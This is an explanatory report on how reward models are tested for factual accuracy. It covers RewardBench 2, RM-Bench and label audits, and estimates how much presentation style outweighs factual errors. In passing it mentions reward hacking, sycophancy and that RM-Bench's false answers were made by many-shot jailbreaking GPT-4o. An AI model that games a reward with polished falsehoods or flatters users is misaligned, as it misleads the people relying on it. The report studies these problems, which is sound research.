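# Factual-accuracy tests for reward models, and whether low scores mean that RLHF rewards false answers

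## How preferences become a reward, and what the tests measure

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, the reward model learns to predict which ones they choose, and a language model (the policy) then learns to write answers that score highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 and credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT.

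If a reward model scores fluent false answers above plainly written true ones, the policy may learn to write fluent falsehoods. To check for this, researchers give reward models answers known to be true or false and count how often the true one scores higher. Three such tests are the Factuality items of *RewardBench 2* by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), the Chat items of *RM-Bench* by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) and the Knowledge pairs of *JudgeBench* by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024). Reward models do far better than guessing on some of these items and worse than guessing on others. Whether a low test score indicates a problem for RLHF depends on how the test works and on the steps between a reward model's score and a finished chatbot.

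### From choices to a score

RLHF starts from a language model that already answers questions. A model trained only on web text just continues the text it is given. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B correctly completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006, then goes on to write about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Training on good questions and answers before RLHF teaches the model to answer questions instead.

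Next, a labeller sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Some projects also ask how much better it is, or have labellers rank four or more answers at once, but the data usually end up as preference pairs, each with one prompt, one chosen answer and one rejected answer. Labels can come from members of the public, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also lists expert raters, AI systems and programs that check the answer as sources. GPT-4o made the choices for the 270,000 pairs in one of the two data sets that Malik and colleagues used to train their own reward models.

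To build the reward model, developers take a copy of a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a single output, the score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. They then fit the scores to the choices with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns two scores into the probability that a labeller picks the first answer:

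$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training makes the choices that labellers actually made as probable as possible. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_r) - r(x,y_c)}\right)$$

In an invented example, the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. Answer A is the single word "Canberra", and answer B is a warm, tidy paragraph about Sydney. A half-trained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, and from that gap of 0.8 the formula gives a 69% chance that the labeller picks A. If the labeller did pick A, the loss on this pair is 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the labeller picked B, the loss is 1.17, and training moves the scores in the opposite direction,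 more than twice as strongly.

Suppose 100 labellers compare the same pair and 60 choose the paragraph about Sydney. The loss is lowest when the formula gives A a 40% chance of being preferred, which happens when A scores about 0.41 below B. The calculation doesn't take into account that Canberra is the capital, so a reward model can minimize the loss while scoring the paragraph about Sydney higher.

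Real data sets seldom show one pair to 100 people. The reward model trains on many pairs, once each, and learns whatever features tend to go with being chosen. Some of these, such as length, are easy to detect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a paper on biases in preference models, cites earlier studies which found that longer answers tend to win in preference data. Truth is usually harder to detect than length, and the loss gives it no extra weight.

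A reward model therefore has to learn about truth from the labels. Developers can build pairs in which the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is wrong, and Lambert points out that a reward model fitted to such pairs is still an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the same loss. But the model may not learn to recognize truth even when every label is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, the pairs may teach coarse preferences about format or refusal and nothing about subtle truthfulness.

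Malik and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the data matter this much. They trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model on two collections of preference pairs. On RewardBench 2 Factuality, where guessing scores 25%, the best model trained on the GPT-4o-labelled collection scored 74.3%, and the best trained on the other collection scored 62.9%. The collections differ in size as well as content (270,000 pairs against 80,000), so we can't attribute the gap to label quality alone.

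The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. A score of 4.5 therefore has no meaning on its own, which is why the standard tests compare answers to the same prompt.

### From a score to a trained policy

In the last step the policy writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as. With $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, the policy maximises

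$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The penalty is needed because the reward only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized too strongly for it can learn to give answers that score well without being good. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each policy update and samples new answers throughout training.

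Two other techniques use preferences without this loop. In best-of-N, the language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one, with no further training of the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The policy gives each answer an implied score, which depends on how much more likely the policy makes that answer than the starting model did. DPO uses the same kind of logistic loss, so truth again affects training only through the labels. Researchers can use the implied scores to run the same tests on a DPO model as on a reward model.

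Many leaderboards list LLM judges alongside reward models. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to compare or rate answers. A judge that compares sees both answers at once, while a reward model scores each one separately, and this difference affects how to interpret their results. Tan and colleagues expect judges and reward models to converge, since developers can also use a judge's verdicts as a training signal.

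RLHF is now only part of the training a chatbot receives after learning from web text. Lambert divides this later training into three parts: instruction tuning, preference tuning (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. He describes preference tuning as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A weakness in preference-based reward models is therefore a weakness in one part of the training, though that part shapes how an answer sounds.

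### Accuracy and chance

For each pair of answers, the reward model scores the chosen and the rejected answer, and the test counts a success if the chosen answer scores higher. Accuracy is the share of successes. On a factual test, the chosen answer is the true one, even if a labeller might have preferred the other.

Random scoring would get 50% on tests that compare two answers. Most items in RewardBench 2 have one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest, so random scoring would get 25% on them. A score of 60% is therefore a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score on pairs, and nearly half of the way on sets of four.

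An LLM judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first, so Tan and colleagues run each judge twice on JudgeBench, swapping the order, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guessed at random would pick the right answer on both runs only 25% of the time. Reward models have no answer order to swap, so chance for them is 50%. A score of 45% is therefore above chance for a judge but below chance for a reward model.

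A random scorer's results also vary more on a smaller test. About 95% of the time, it would score between 42% and 58% on the 154 pairs in JudgeBench Knowledge, and between 21% and 29% on the 475 prompts in RewardBench 2 Factuality.

A score far below chance means something different from a score near chance. If a reward model scores 30% on pairs, reversing all its choices would give 70%, so its scores quite reliably track something associated with wrong answers.

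### Why the first RewardBench was not enough

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first broad benchmark for reward models. Developers had previously tested reward models mostly on leftover data from earlier RLHF projects, where accuracy peaked at 60 to 70% because labellers disagreed with one another. RewardBench used pairs of answers in which one was verified as better, covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 models on it.

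Many of RewardBench's chat pairs compare a strong model's answer with a weak one's, such as GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B or Llama 2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B. Of the top 20 open reward models, 18 scored above 90% on the Chat section. Liu and colleagues objected that such pairs can't show whether a reward model notices a subtle error, because the two answers differ in many other ways. A reward model could score well by recognising the style of a powerful language model.

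The objection doesn't apply to all of RewardBench. Its Chat Hard section includes polished answers to a slightly different question, and several reward models scored below 50% there. Its code pairs often differ by only one or two tokens. But the best models reached 97% on the mathematics and code pairs, which Tan and colleagues attribute to likely contamination, because developers now train reward models on some of the same data. No subset dealt specifically with factual errors in ordinary prose. Researchers responded with harder tests. In RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a single model writes both answers in a factual pair. RewardBench 2 uses mostly unpublished prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

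### Three claims that need separate evidence

People draw three claims from low scores on these tests, and the claims are easy to confuse. The detection claim is that reward models fail to separate true answers from false ones. The presentation claim is that reward models score a false answer higher when it is better presented. The training claim is that training a policy against reward models makes it less truthful.

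An example from Liu and colleagues shows the difference between the detection and presentation claims. They gave one reward model three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A false copy, with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", scored 4.47, and a longer version of the false answer scored 4.66. The gap of 0.01 is close to a coin toss under the Bradley–Terry formula, so the model effectively failed to detect the error. An accuracy test would still count that pair as a success. The longer false answer outscored the correct one, which the formula gives a 46% chance of being preferred. One prompt can't show how often either failure happens. Testing the detection claim requires measuring accuracy on many pairs matched in style. Testing the presentation claim also requires pairs in which style favours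 the false answer, so that comparing them with the matched pairs can show whether style made the difference.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* measured how well superficial features of responses predict which ones are preferred. On average, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with people's choices. The models tended to prefer features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. This doesn't show that the models prefer false answers, because a reward model might favour the longer of two true answers and still score a false one lower.

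No test of a reward model alone can establish the training claim, which is the one people care about most. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, that reward models therefore learn to score confidence highly, and that policies then learn to produce what looks like knowledge. This may happen, but any of these steps can fail. The labels may come from a program that checks answers rather than from raters. Or the reward model may favour confidence while the policy can already answer correctly, in which case training could simply teach it to state correct answers more confidently.

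RLHF could also reward false answers in ways that the accuracy tests miss. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) cites earlier work in which optimising against preference models can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy, or agreement with the user's views. A test that never mentions the user's views would not detect this, and a test that compares two confident answers would not show how a reward model scores "I don't know".

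*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes from work on reward hacking that a reward model's high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee a well-behaved policy, and Malik and colleagues call accuracy necessary but not sufficient for strong RLHF training. Evidence that RLHF rewards false answers has to come from the policy, by measuring how often its factual answers are true before and after preference training.

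## RewardBench 2 Factuality: one accurate answer among four

On the Factuality subset of RewardBench 2, the leading reward models score the accurate answer highest out of four about 80% of the time or more, where guessing would get 25%. This is good evidence against the blunt form of the detection claim, that reward models can't separate true answers from false ones. But the accuracy labels came from two language models, so the result depends on which errors those models could detect.

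### Building an item

Malik and colleagues started from unreleased questions that people had asked a chatbot and agreed to share. The questions came from the project behind WildChat, a public collection of such conversations. The team found no overlap between the prompts and twenty common evaluations, so a reward model trained before the benchmark came out is unlikely to have been trained on them.

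Nine language models wrote the answers, ranging from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sometimes they simply answered the question, and sometimes a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's question) told them to make subtle factual errors. Errors that a model made on its own are natural errors, and those it made under the instruction are induced errors.

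GPT-4o then labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and Malik and colleagues made each item from one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of the four was the most accurate and discarded the item if Claude picked a different answer from GPT-4o's. This removed about 30% of the items.

That description comes from the paper's appendix. The main text describes a stricter procedure, in which two models label every answer independently and a label is kept only if they agree. If the appendix is right and Claude only picks the most accurate of four answers, it can agree with GPT-4o even when the chosen answer contains a mistake, as long as the others contain worse mistakes. Its choice also doesn't confirm that the other three answers are false.

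The counts don't quite match either. The appendix gives 213 natural and 269 induced cases, a total of 482, while the main text gives 475. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), which uses the benchmark's data, also gives 475, so that total is probably right. The split is roughly 45% natural to 55% induced.

One item is a question about the basic differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. The chosen answer correctly describes them as two distinct formats and lists how they differ. The first rejected answer includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes in Test matches. The second correctly states that each team gets two innings in a Test but limits each innings to 90 minutes, although a Test can last five days. The third wrongly states that each team plays at least four innings, and includes a muddled passage about whether one-day cricket has changed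 its name.

The 90-minute limit appears in an otherwise sensible answer, so catching it takes some knowledge of cricket. The muddled passage is easier to reject, because a reward model without that knowledge might still score it low for incoherence. To get the item right, the model has to score the accurate answer above all three false ones, so the result depends largely on the hardest of them.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

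Malik and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 or earlier. LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, an LLM judge from Contextual AI, had the best score on Factuality, at 87.2%. The best model that outputs a score directly was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, at 84.6%. Claude Opus 4, used as a judge, got 82.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 67.4%. With 475 items, sampling error is about three points either way, and the gap between the top two is 12 questions.

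Results from 2026 are more limited than one would expect. *VERA* (2026), an October paper on LLM judges, still uses the published 2025 scores of Claude and Gemini models as its outside reference. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares about twenty systems by their average over all of RewardBench 2. The highest average, 78.2%, belongs to another of the Skywork V2 models from the 2025 comparison.

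*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Factuality score of 84.4%, which appears to be the highest in 2026 for a named model and method. It may not be the record, since Wizwand's *reward model evaluation* page, which collects benchmark results, lists 88.2% for a method identified only as "Scalar RM".

Yue and colleagues reached their 84.4% by improving the instructions given to a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without retraining it. They had the same model write judging guidance from its past verdicts and the correct labels on 100 of the 475 items. They tried several drafts on those 100 items, kept the best, and tested it on the other 375. The judge scored 69.1% with a plain prompt and 65.0% when it wrote new criteria for each question. The guidance raised the plain-prompt score by 15 points without adding to the model's factual knowledge.

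Part of that gain may come from learning patterns specific to this benchmark, since the guidance was fitted to 100 of its labels. But the plain judge clearly missed errors that it had the knowledge to catch.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3%, even though Malik and colleagues had removed every item on which it disagreed with GPT-4o's choice. During the filtering, they had asked it for the most accurate answer. In the test, they either asked it for the best of the four or had it rate each answer alone from 1 to 10, and reported whichever method worked better. A judge looking for the best answer may focus on completeness or clarity without examining the facts closely. Random variation between runs could also explain some of the shortfall.

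Some reward models do badly on this subset. Yue and colleagues tested four that write out their reasoning before they choose. The three built on 7-billion-parameter models scored between 36% and 40%, and a 32-billion-parameter one scored 55%. Some small reasoning models are therefore fairly close to chance on this subset, while the leading reward models are far above it.

### What a score out of four means for pairs

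Most tests of reward models use pairs of answers, so it helps to estimate what a four-way score would be on pairs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse choices between noisy signals, offers a simple model. Suppose that the scores of false answers form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of true answers form an identical curve, with its centre higher by $d$. The model gets an item right if the true answer's score $x$ beats all three false ones:

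$$P_4 = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^3\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the bell curve, and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one false answer scores below $x$. With two answers, what matters is the difference between two scores, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$P_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The first equation has no neat solution for $d$, but it can be solved by trial. A gap of $d = 1.4$ gives $P_4 = 67\%$, $d = 2.0$ gives 82%, and $d \approx 1.68$ gives 75%. With $d \approx 1.68$, the second equation gives $\Phi(1.68/1.414) = \Phi(1.19)$, or about 88%. A reward model that finds the accurate answer among four 75% of the time would therefore pick the accurate answer over a single inaccurate one about 88% of the time.

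Taking the cube root of 0.75 gives a 91% chance of winning a single pair, but this treats the three comparisons as independent. They all involve the same true answer, so if it happens to score low, it will probably lose more than once. Extending the Bradley–Terry formula to four options gives the true answer a probability of $e^{\Delta}/(e^{\Delta}+3)$ of winning, where $\Delta$ is its lead over each false answer. For this to equal 75%, $e^{\Delta}$ must be 9, and the chance of winning a single pair is 9/10. The choice of model changes the estimate by only a couple of points.

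| Scorer | Kind | Reported by | Score out of four | Rough equivalent on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | LLM judge | Malik and colleagues | 87.2% | 95% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | Malik and colleagues | 84.6% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with guidance | LLM judge | Yue and colleagues | 84.4% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | Malik and colleagues | 82.7% | 92% |
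| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plain prompt | LLM judge | Yue and colleagues | 69.1% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | Malik and colleagues | 67.4% | 84% |
| RRM-7B | Reasoning reward model | Yue and colleagues | 36.0% | 61% |
| Random scorer | | | 25% | 50% |

The weak assumption is that all three false answers are equally hard to reject. Suppose that in every item two of them are as easy to spot as the muddled cricket answer, and only one is subtle. Then a model that scores 75% on the benchmark prefers the accurate answer to the subtle false one only about 75% of the time. Its average over all pairs would be about 92%, which would hide its weakness on subtle errors.

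### The training pairs matter more than the size of the model

An ordinary reward model takes no instructions, so its training pairs matter more. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, which makes it possible to see how much difference the pairs make.

They trained reward models on the Tulu mix (larger, labelled by GPT-4o), on the Skywork mix (smaller, selected from existing preference data), and on both together. The table shows the best model for each combination, on Factuality and on the Focus subset. In Focus, the rejected answers respond to a slightly altered version of the question, so the reward model has to detect that they are off topic.

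| Starting model | Factuality: Tulu mix | Factuality: Skywork mix | Factuality: both | Focus: Tulu mix | Focus: Skywork mix | Focus: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 74.3 | 62.9 | 73.3 | 71.3 | 93.7 | 88.9 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 72.6 | 63.2 | 75.2 | 72.3 | 89.3 | 85.5 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 72.4 | 60.2 | 76.4 | 72.5 | 86.3 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 69.1 | 60.6 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 81.4 |
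| Llama 8B Instruct | 75.4 | 62.5 | 74.3 | 76.2 | 92.3 | 90.7 |

The first three starting models are the same Llama-based model at successive stages of its later training. On Tulu 8B SFT, the version after instruction tuning, the Tulu mix scores 11 points higher on Factuality and 22 points lower on Focus. It scores higher on Factuality and lower on Focus for all five starting models.

If the Tulu mix had won on Factuality only because it is more than three times larger, it should have won on Focus too, so the content of the pairs must matter. Content also matters more than the size of the model. Training the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu SFT on the Tulu mix raised Factuality to 79.6%, a gain of about five points, roughly half of what switching from the Skywork mix to the Tulu mix added.

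A developer looking only at the average over all subsets could pick the wrong model. On Tulu 8B SFT, the Skywork mix gives a higher average than the other collection (66.7% against 63.5%) but is much worse at catching factual errors. Training on both collections keeps most of each advantage. Factuality also predicted results better than any other subset in the best-of-N experiments that Malik and colleagues ran alongside PPO training.

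GPT-4o labelled both the Tulu mix and the Factuality answers, so a reward model trained on its choices may have learned to recognise accurate answers, or may have partly learned to recognise answers that GPT-4o labels accurate. Claude's check removes many of the mistakes that only GPT-4o makes, but not those that both models make. Testing the same reward models on answers that people had checked against sources would show how much of the 11 points comes from recognising accurate answers.

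### How far to trust the labels

If GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both judge a false statement to be true, they label an answer that repeats it "accurate". That answer can't be used as one of the false answers, and it may even be the chosen one. GPT-4o also wrote some of the answers that it later labelled, so its misconceptions could affect both the answers and the labels. The benchmark therefore measures only how well reward models detect errors that these two models can already detect. The 30% of items that the team discarded probably included many of the harder cases.

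Malik and colleagues built trial versions of the subset and found that reward models did worst when all the false answers contained natural errors. They took this as a sign that reward models are good at noticing induced errors. They still included induced errors, because natural ones alone would have left too few items. Whether the four answers came from one language model or several made no clear difference.

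During RLHF, though, the policy isn't instructed to make mistakes, so its errors are natural ones. A reward model's score on the mixed subset probably overstates how well it would detect these errors.

The most thorough later audit of the labels comes from Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. Land had also worked on RewardBench 2. Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the difficulty of each question. Land and Bikel used 114 models as test-takers. For each item, they modelled the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ agrees with the benchmark's label as

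$$P = c + (u - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic curve, $b$ is the difficulty, $a$ sets how steeply success rises with ability, $c$ is the success rate of very weak models, and $u$ is the rate that very strong models approach. Then they fitted each item twice, once with $u = 1$ and once with $u = 0$. With $u = 0$, stronger models agree with the label less and less often. If that version fits better, the label is suspect.

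They flagged 37 of the 380 Factuality items they examined, or 10%. The other RewardBench 2 subsets range from 7% to 21%, so Factuality isn't unusual. To check the method, they had GPT-5.4 review items from all their benchmarks, with strong models' arguments for both sides. It judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. If the same rate held for Factuality, about 30 of the 380 labels would be wrong or debatable. A perfect fact-checker would then score in the low nineties, and LMUnit's 87.2% would leave little room for improvement.

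The audit can err in both directions. It can flag a correct label when weak models guess and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer, as happens with popular misconceptions. It can also miss a wrong label, because GPT-5.4 is itself a language model, and a false belief shared by all the strong models would pass the audit just as it passed the original labelling.

Land and Bikel also found that Factuality had the lowest value of $a$ among the 32 subsets they fitted, 3.6, while the other RewardBench 2 subsets ranged from 5.8 to 9.9. This means that general ability predicts success less sharply on Factuality than on any other subset they fitted, which is consistent with the mid-2025 scores, where an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4. The cause could be noisy labels, or identifying factual errors could be a somewhat separate skill, but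 the fit can't distinguish between these explanations.

They conclude more broadly that reward models specialise in stylistic preference over factual knowledge, because the six they studied did relatively better on preference benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, than on multiple-choice questions, particularly in mathematics. But for those questions they had the models score bare answer options, which are very different from the chatbot replies that reward models train on. The weaker results may reflect this format as much as a lack of knowledge, and the differences were modest.

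They also found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 84.6% on Factuality, often reproduced apparent labelling errors. On items flagged as mislabelled across the preference benchmarks, its choice matched the suspect label 78% of the time, against 38% for other reward models. The benchmark's items, or close copies, could have been in its training data, which came from 40 million pairs in public collections. Or its developers may have tuned it towards public benchmarks. Skywork hasn't released the data, so outsiders can't check.

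If the 78% and 38% rates hold on Factuality, the extra agreement on a tenth of the items adds about four points, and without it the score would fall from 84.6% to around 81%. Malik and colleagues' best 70-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the two collections combined, scored 81.3%.

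## RM-Bench: a factual error set against better presentation

Liu and colleagues presented RM-Bench at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. It controls how answers look, unlike RewardBench 2, where a reward model may choose the accurate answer out of four partly because it is longer or tidier. Each Chat item in RM-Bench has a true answer and a false one, both written in three styles. In the 2024 tests, most reward models chose the true answer 60% to 80% of the time when the styles matched. When the false answer had the more elaborate style, most chose the true one less than 40% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

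### How the Chat items are made

Liu and colleagues began with AlpacaEval, a public collection of chatbot prompts, and removed 286 that don't call for factual knowledge, such as "How are you feeling today?". GPT-4o answered the remaining 519, and its responses served as the true answers.

GPT-4o also wrote the false answers, by adding errors to its own true ones. Chatbots may refuse to write falsehoods, so Liu and colleagues used many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of an unwanted behaviour so that the model continues the pattern. Their prompt contains 23 examples of correct sentences with an error added. One gives the human knee a third cruciate ligament, and another credits relativity to Isaac Newton. All the Chat errors were therefore added deliberately, and reward models seem to detect such errors more easily than a policy's own mistakes.

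Human annotators then checked that the true answer was correct and that the false one contained the intended error. Liu and colleagues dropped the prompt if either answer failed. They report the number of remaining prompts as 183 in the description and 129 in a summary table. The published Chat accuracies fit 183. For example, 79.96% is 439 successes in 549 comparisons, with three comparisons for each of 183 prompts. With 129 prompts there would be 387 comparisons, and no whole number of successes gives that percentage.

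But Yue and colleagues count 129 Chat items in the data they used, as do Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) in *Patterning in Practice*, so Liu and colleagues probably removed 54 items after calculating the accuracies. This doesn't seem to have changed the results much. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) retested two of the 2024 reward models and got Chat averages of 69.8% and 72.2%, compared with 69.5% and 71.2% originally.

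### Nine comparisons for each question

GPT-4o's usual answers are detailed and formatted in Markdown, a markup for headings, lists and bold text. Liu and colleagues had it make a plain-text copy of each answer, then a concise summary of that copy. They describe the human check before this rewriting, so a summary could have lost its error without anyone noticing.

Pairing each of the three versions of the true answer with each of the three versions of the false one gives nine comparisons, which Liu and colleagues average in groups of three. In the Normal group, both answers have the same style. In the Easy group, the true answer has the more elaborate style, and in the Hard group, the false answer does. This report calls the Normal average matched-style accuracy, the Easy average style-aided accuracy, and the Hard average style-opposed accuracy.

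The table shows the group for each comparison and how much longer the true answer is on average, in tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads).

| Style of the true answer | False answer concise | False answer detailed | False answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal, 0 | Hard, −366 | Hard, −449 |
| Detailed | Easy, +311 | Normal, −55 | Hard, −138 |
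| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy, +383 | Easy, +17 | Normal, −66 |

The detailed false answers are about 16% longer than the detailed true ones, so a reward model that favours length is at a small disadvantage even on Normal, where both answers have the same style.

The larger problem is that the concise versions also contain less information. A 40-token summary leaves out most of what a 400-token answer contains, and most of the longer answer may be true. In two of the three Hard comparisons, a reward model that chooses the false answer may be favoring the more informative answer despite its one error, as a person reasonably might. Only the third, between a detailed true answer and a false answer formatted in Markdown, comes close to testing presentation alone.

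Low Hard scores are still a problem despite that objection, because during RLHF a policy trained against such a reward model would get a higher reward for a long answer with an error than for a short correct one. But Hard accuracy measures a preference for completeness as well as for polish.

### What the cat example shows

In the Schrödinger's cat example, the error lowered the answer's score from the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B by only 0.01. A closing clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics", which adds almost no information, raised the score by 0.19.

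This model usually does better. Across the Chat items, it scored the true answer higher in 75.2% of matched-style comparisons, which would be unlikely if errors typically lowered its scores by only 0.01. When style favoured the false answer, it scored the true one higher 38.1% of the time.

The error in this example is also less clear-cut than Liu and colleagues suggest. Superposition is the standard short answer, but in the thought experiment the cat's state does become entangled with that of the radioactive atom. Schrödinger introduced the term "entanglement" in 1935, the same year he published the thought experiment. A reward model that knows physics well might have some reason to score the two answers close together.

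### How much style weighs against an error

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall average in the 2024 tests. On Chat it scored 79.96% when the two answers had matched styles, 94.72% when the true answer had the better style and 33.88% when the false answer did. Nemotron-340B-Reward, a far larger model from NVIDIA, scored 75.41%, 86.16% and 52.09%, in the same order.

The bell-curve model used above for RewardBench 2 can put the error and the style cue on one scale. Take the true answer's score minus the false answer's score, and suppose that over many prompts this difference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With matched styles, the centre of the curve is $e$, the weight of the factual error. A more elaborate style shifts the centre by $s$ towards whichever answer has it:

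$$\text{Easy} = \Phi(e+s), \qquad \text{Normal} = \Phi(e), \qquad \text{Hard} = \Phi(e-s)$$

Each accuracy can be converted into a normal deviate, the value whose $\Phi$ equals that accuracy. Skywork's three accuracies become 1.62, 0.84 and −0.42. The error therefore has a weight of 0.84, and the style cue has a weight of 1.02, half the distance between the Easy and Hard values. For this reward model, better presentation counts about as much as being right, or slightly more.

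| Model | Style-opposed | Matched-style | Style-aided | Weight of error, $e$ | Weight of style, $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 80.0% | 94.7% | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 52.1% | 75.4% | 86.2% | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| URM-LLaMa-3-8B | 38.1% | 75.2% | 92.2% | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 12.8% | 65.6% | 93.8% | 0.40 | 1.34 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 80.3% | 82.7% | 72.9% | 0.94 | −0.12 |

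RM-Mistral-7B has the lowest score in the first column, but it can detect errors to some extent, since it scores 65.6% when the two answers have the same style. Style affects its reward more than three times as much as the error does, so it reliably prefers the false answer when that answer is more elaborate.

This is only a rough model. If style always added a fixed amount, Skywork's deviates would be evenly spaced, but they rise by 0.78 from Normal to Easy and fall by 1.26 from Normal to Hard. The true rise is probably larger than 0.78, because each figure averages three comparisons of unequal difficulty, and this averaging lowers a percentage near 100 more than one near 50.

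The test is also small. Each group's three comparisons reuse the same 183 prompts, so a cautious margin of error is about seven points either way. Skywork's 33.9% is clearly below chance, but Nemotron's 52.1% is indistinguishable from it. Of the 36 models that Liu and colleagues tested on Chat, 34 scored above 50% when the styles matched, and 29 scored below 50% when style favored the wrong answer. This supports the presentation claim for most reward models of 2024, but counts against the claim that they couldn't detect factual errors at all.

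### The preference data set the direction

Reward models don't inherently give elaborate answers higher scores. Liu and colleagues tested models from an earlier project that had trained the same 13-billion-parameter language model on four sets of 60,000 preference pairs. For each set, the project trained one model with DPO and one ordinary reward model. HH-RLHF contains human preferences that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. StackExchange uses votes from question-and-answer websites, Chatbot Arena uses votes from people comparing chatbots, and Nectar uses rankings by GPT-4.

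| Training data | DPO: opposed | DPO: matched | DPO: aided | Reward model: opposed | Reward model: matched | Reward model: aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 73.8 | 71.0 | 60.3 | 52.8 | 59.7 | 61.2 |
| StackExchange | 38.8 | 73.4 | 87.1 | 20.2 | 67.2 | 89.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | 22.0 | 76.1 | 96.5 | 12.6 | 54.3 | 87.6 |
| Nectar | 15.1 | 63.6 | 90.2 | 15.9 | 48.1 | 74.5 |

When the false answer had the more elaborate style, the DPO model trained on HH-RLHF chose the true Chat answer 73.8% of the time, and the one trained on Nectar did so 15.1% of the time. When the styles matched, their scores were only about seven points apart, so most of the difference comes from how style affects their choices. Whether people or an AI system supplied the preferences in the training data doesn't explain the difference, because the models trained on Chatbot Arena's human votes favour elaborate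 answers about as strongly as those trained on GPT-4's rankings.

Liu and colleagues didn't test why HH-RLHF is different. It may be different because it dates from 2022, before chatbots routinely wrote in Markdown, and because much of it concerns harmful requests, for which the chosen answer is often a short refusal.

Even a mild preference for longer answers in the data can make a reward model fail many accuracy comparisons. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite earlier work which found that the longer answer is chosen 56% to 63% of the time in open preference data sets. If length were the only cue, a 60% majority would give the longer answer a lead of about 0.4, as in the Canberra example. An accuracy test counts only which score is higher, so a short true answer would lose to a longer false one whenever the error lowered the false answer's score by less than that lead.

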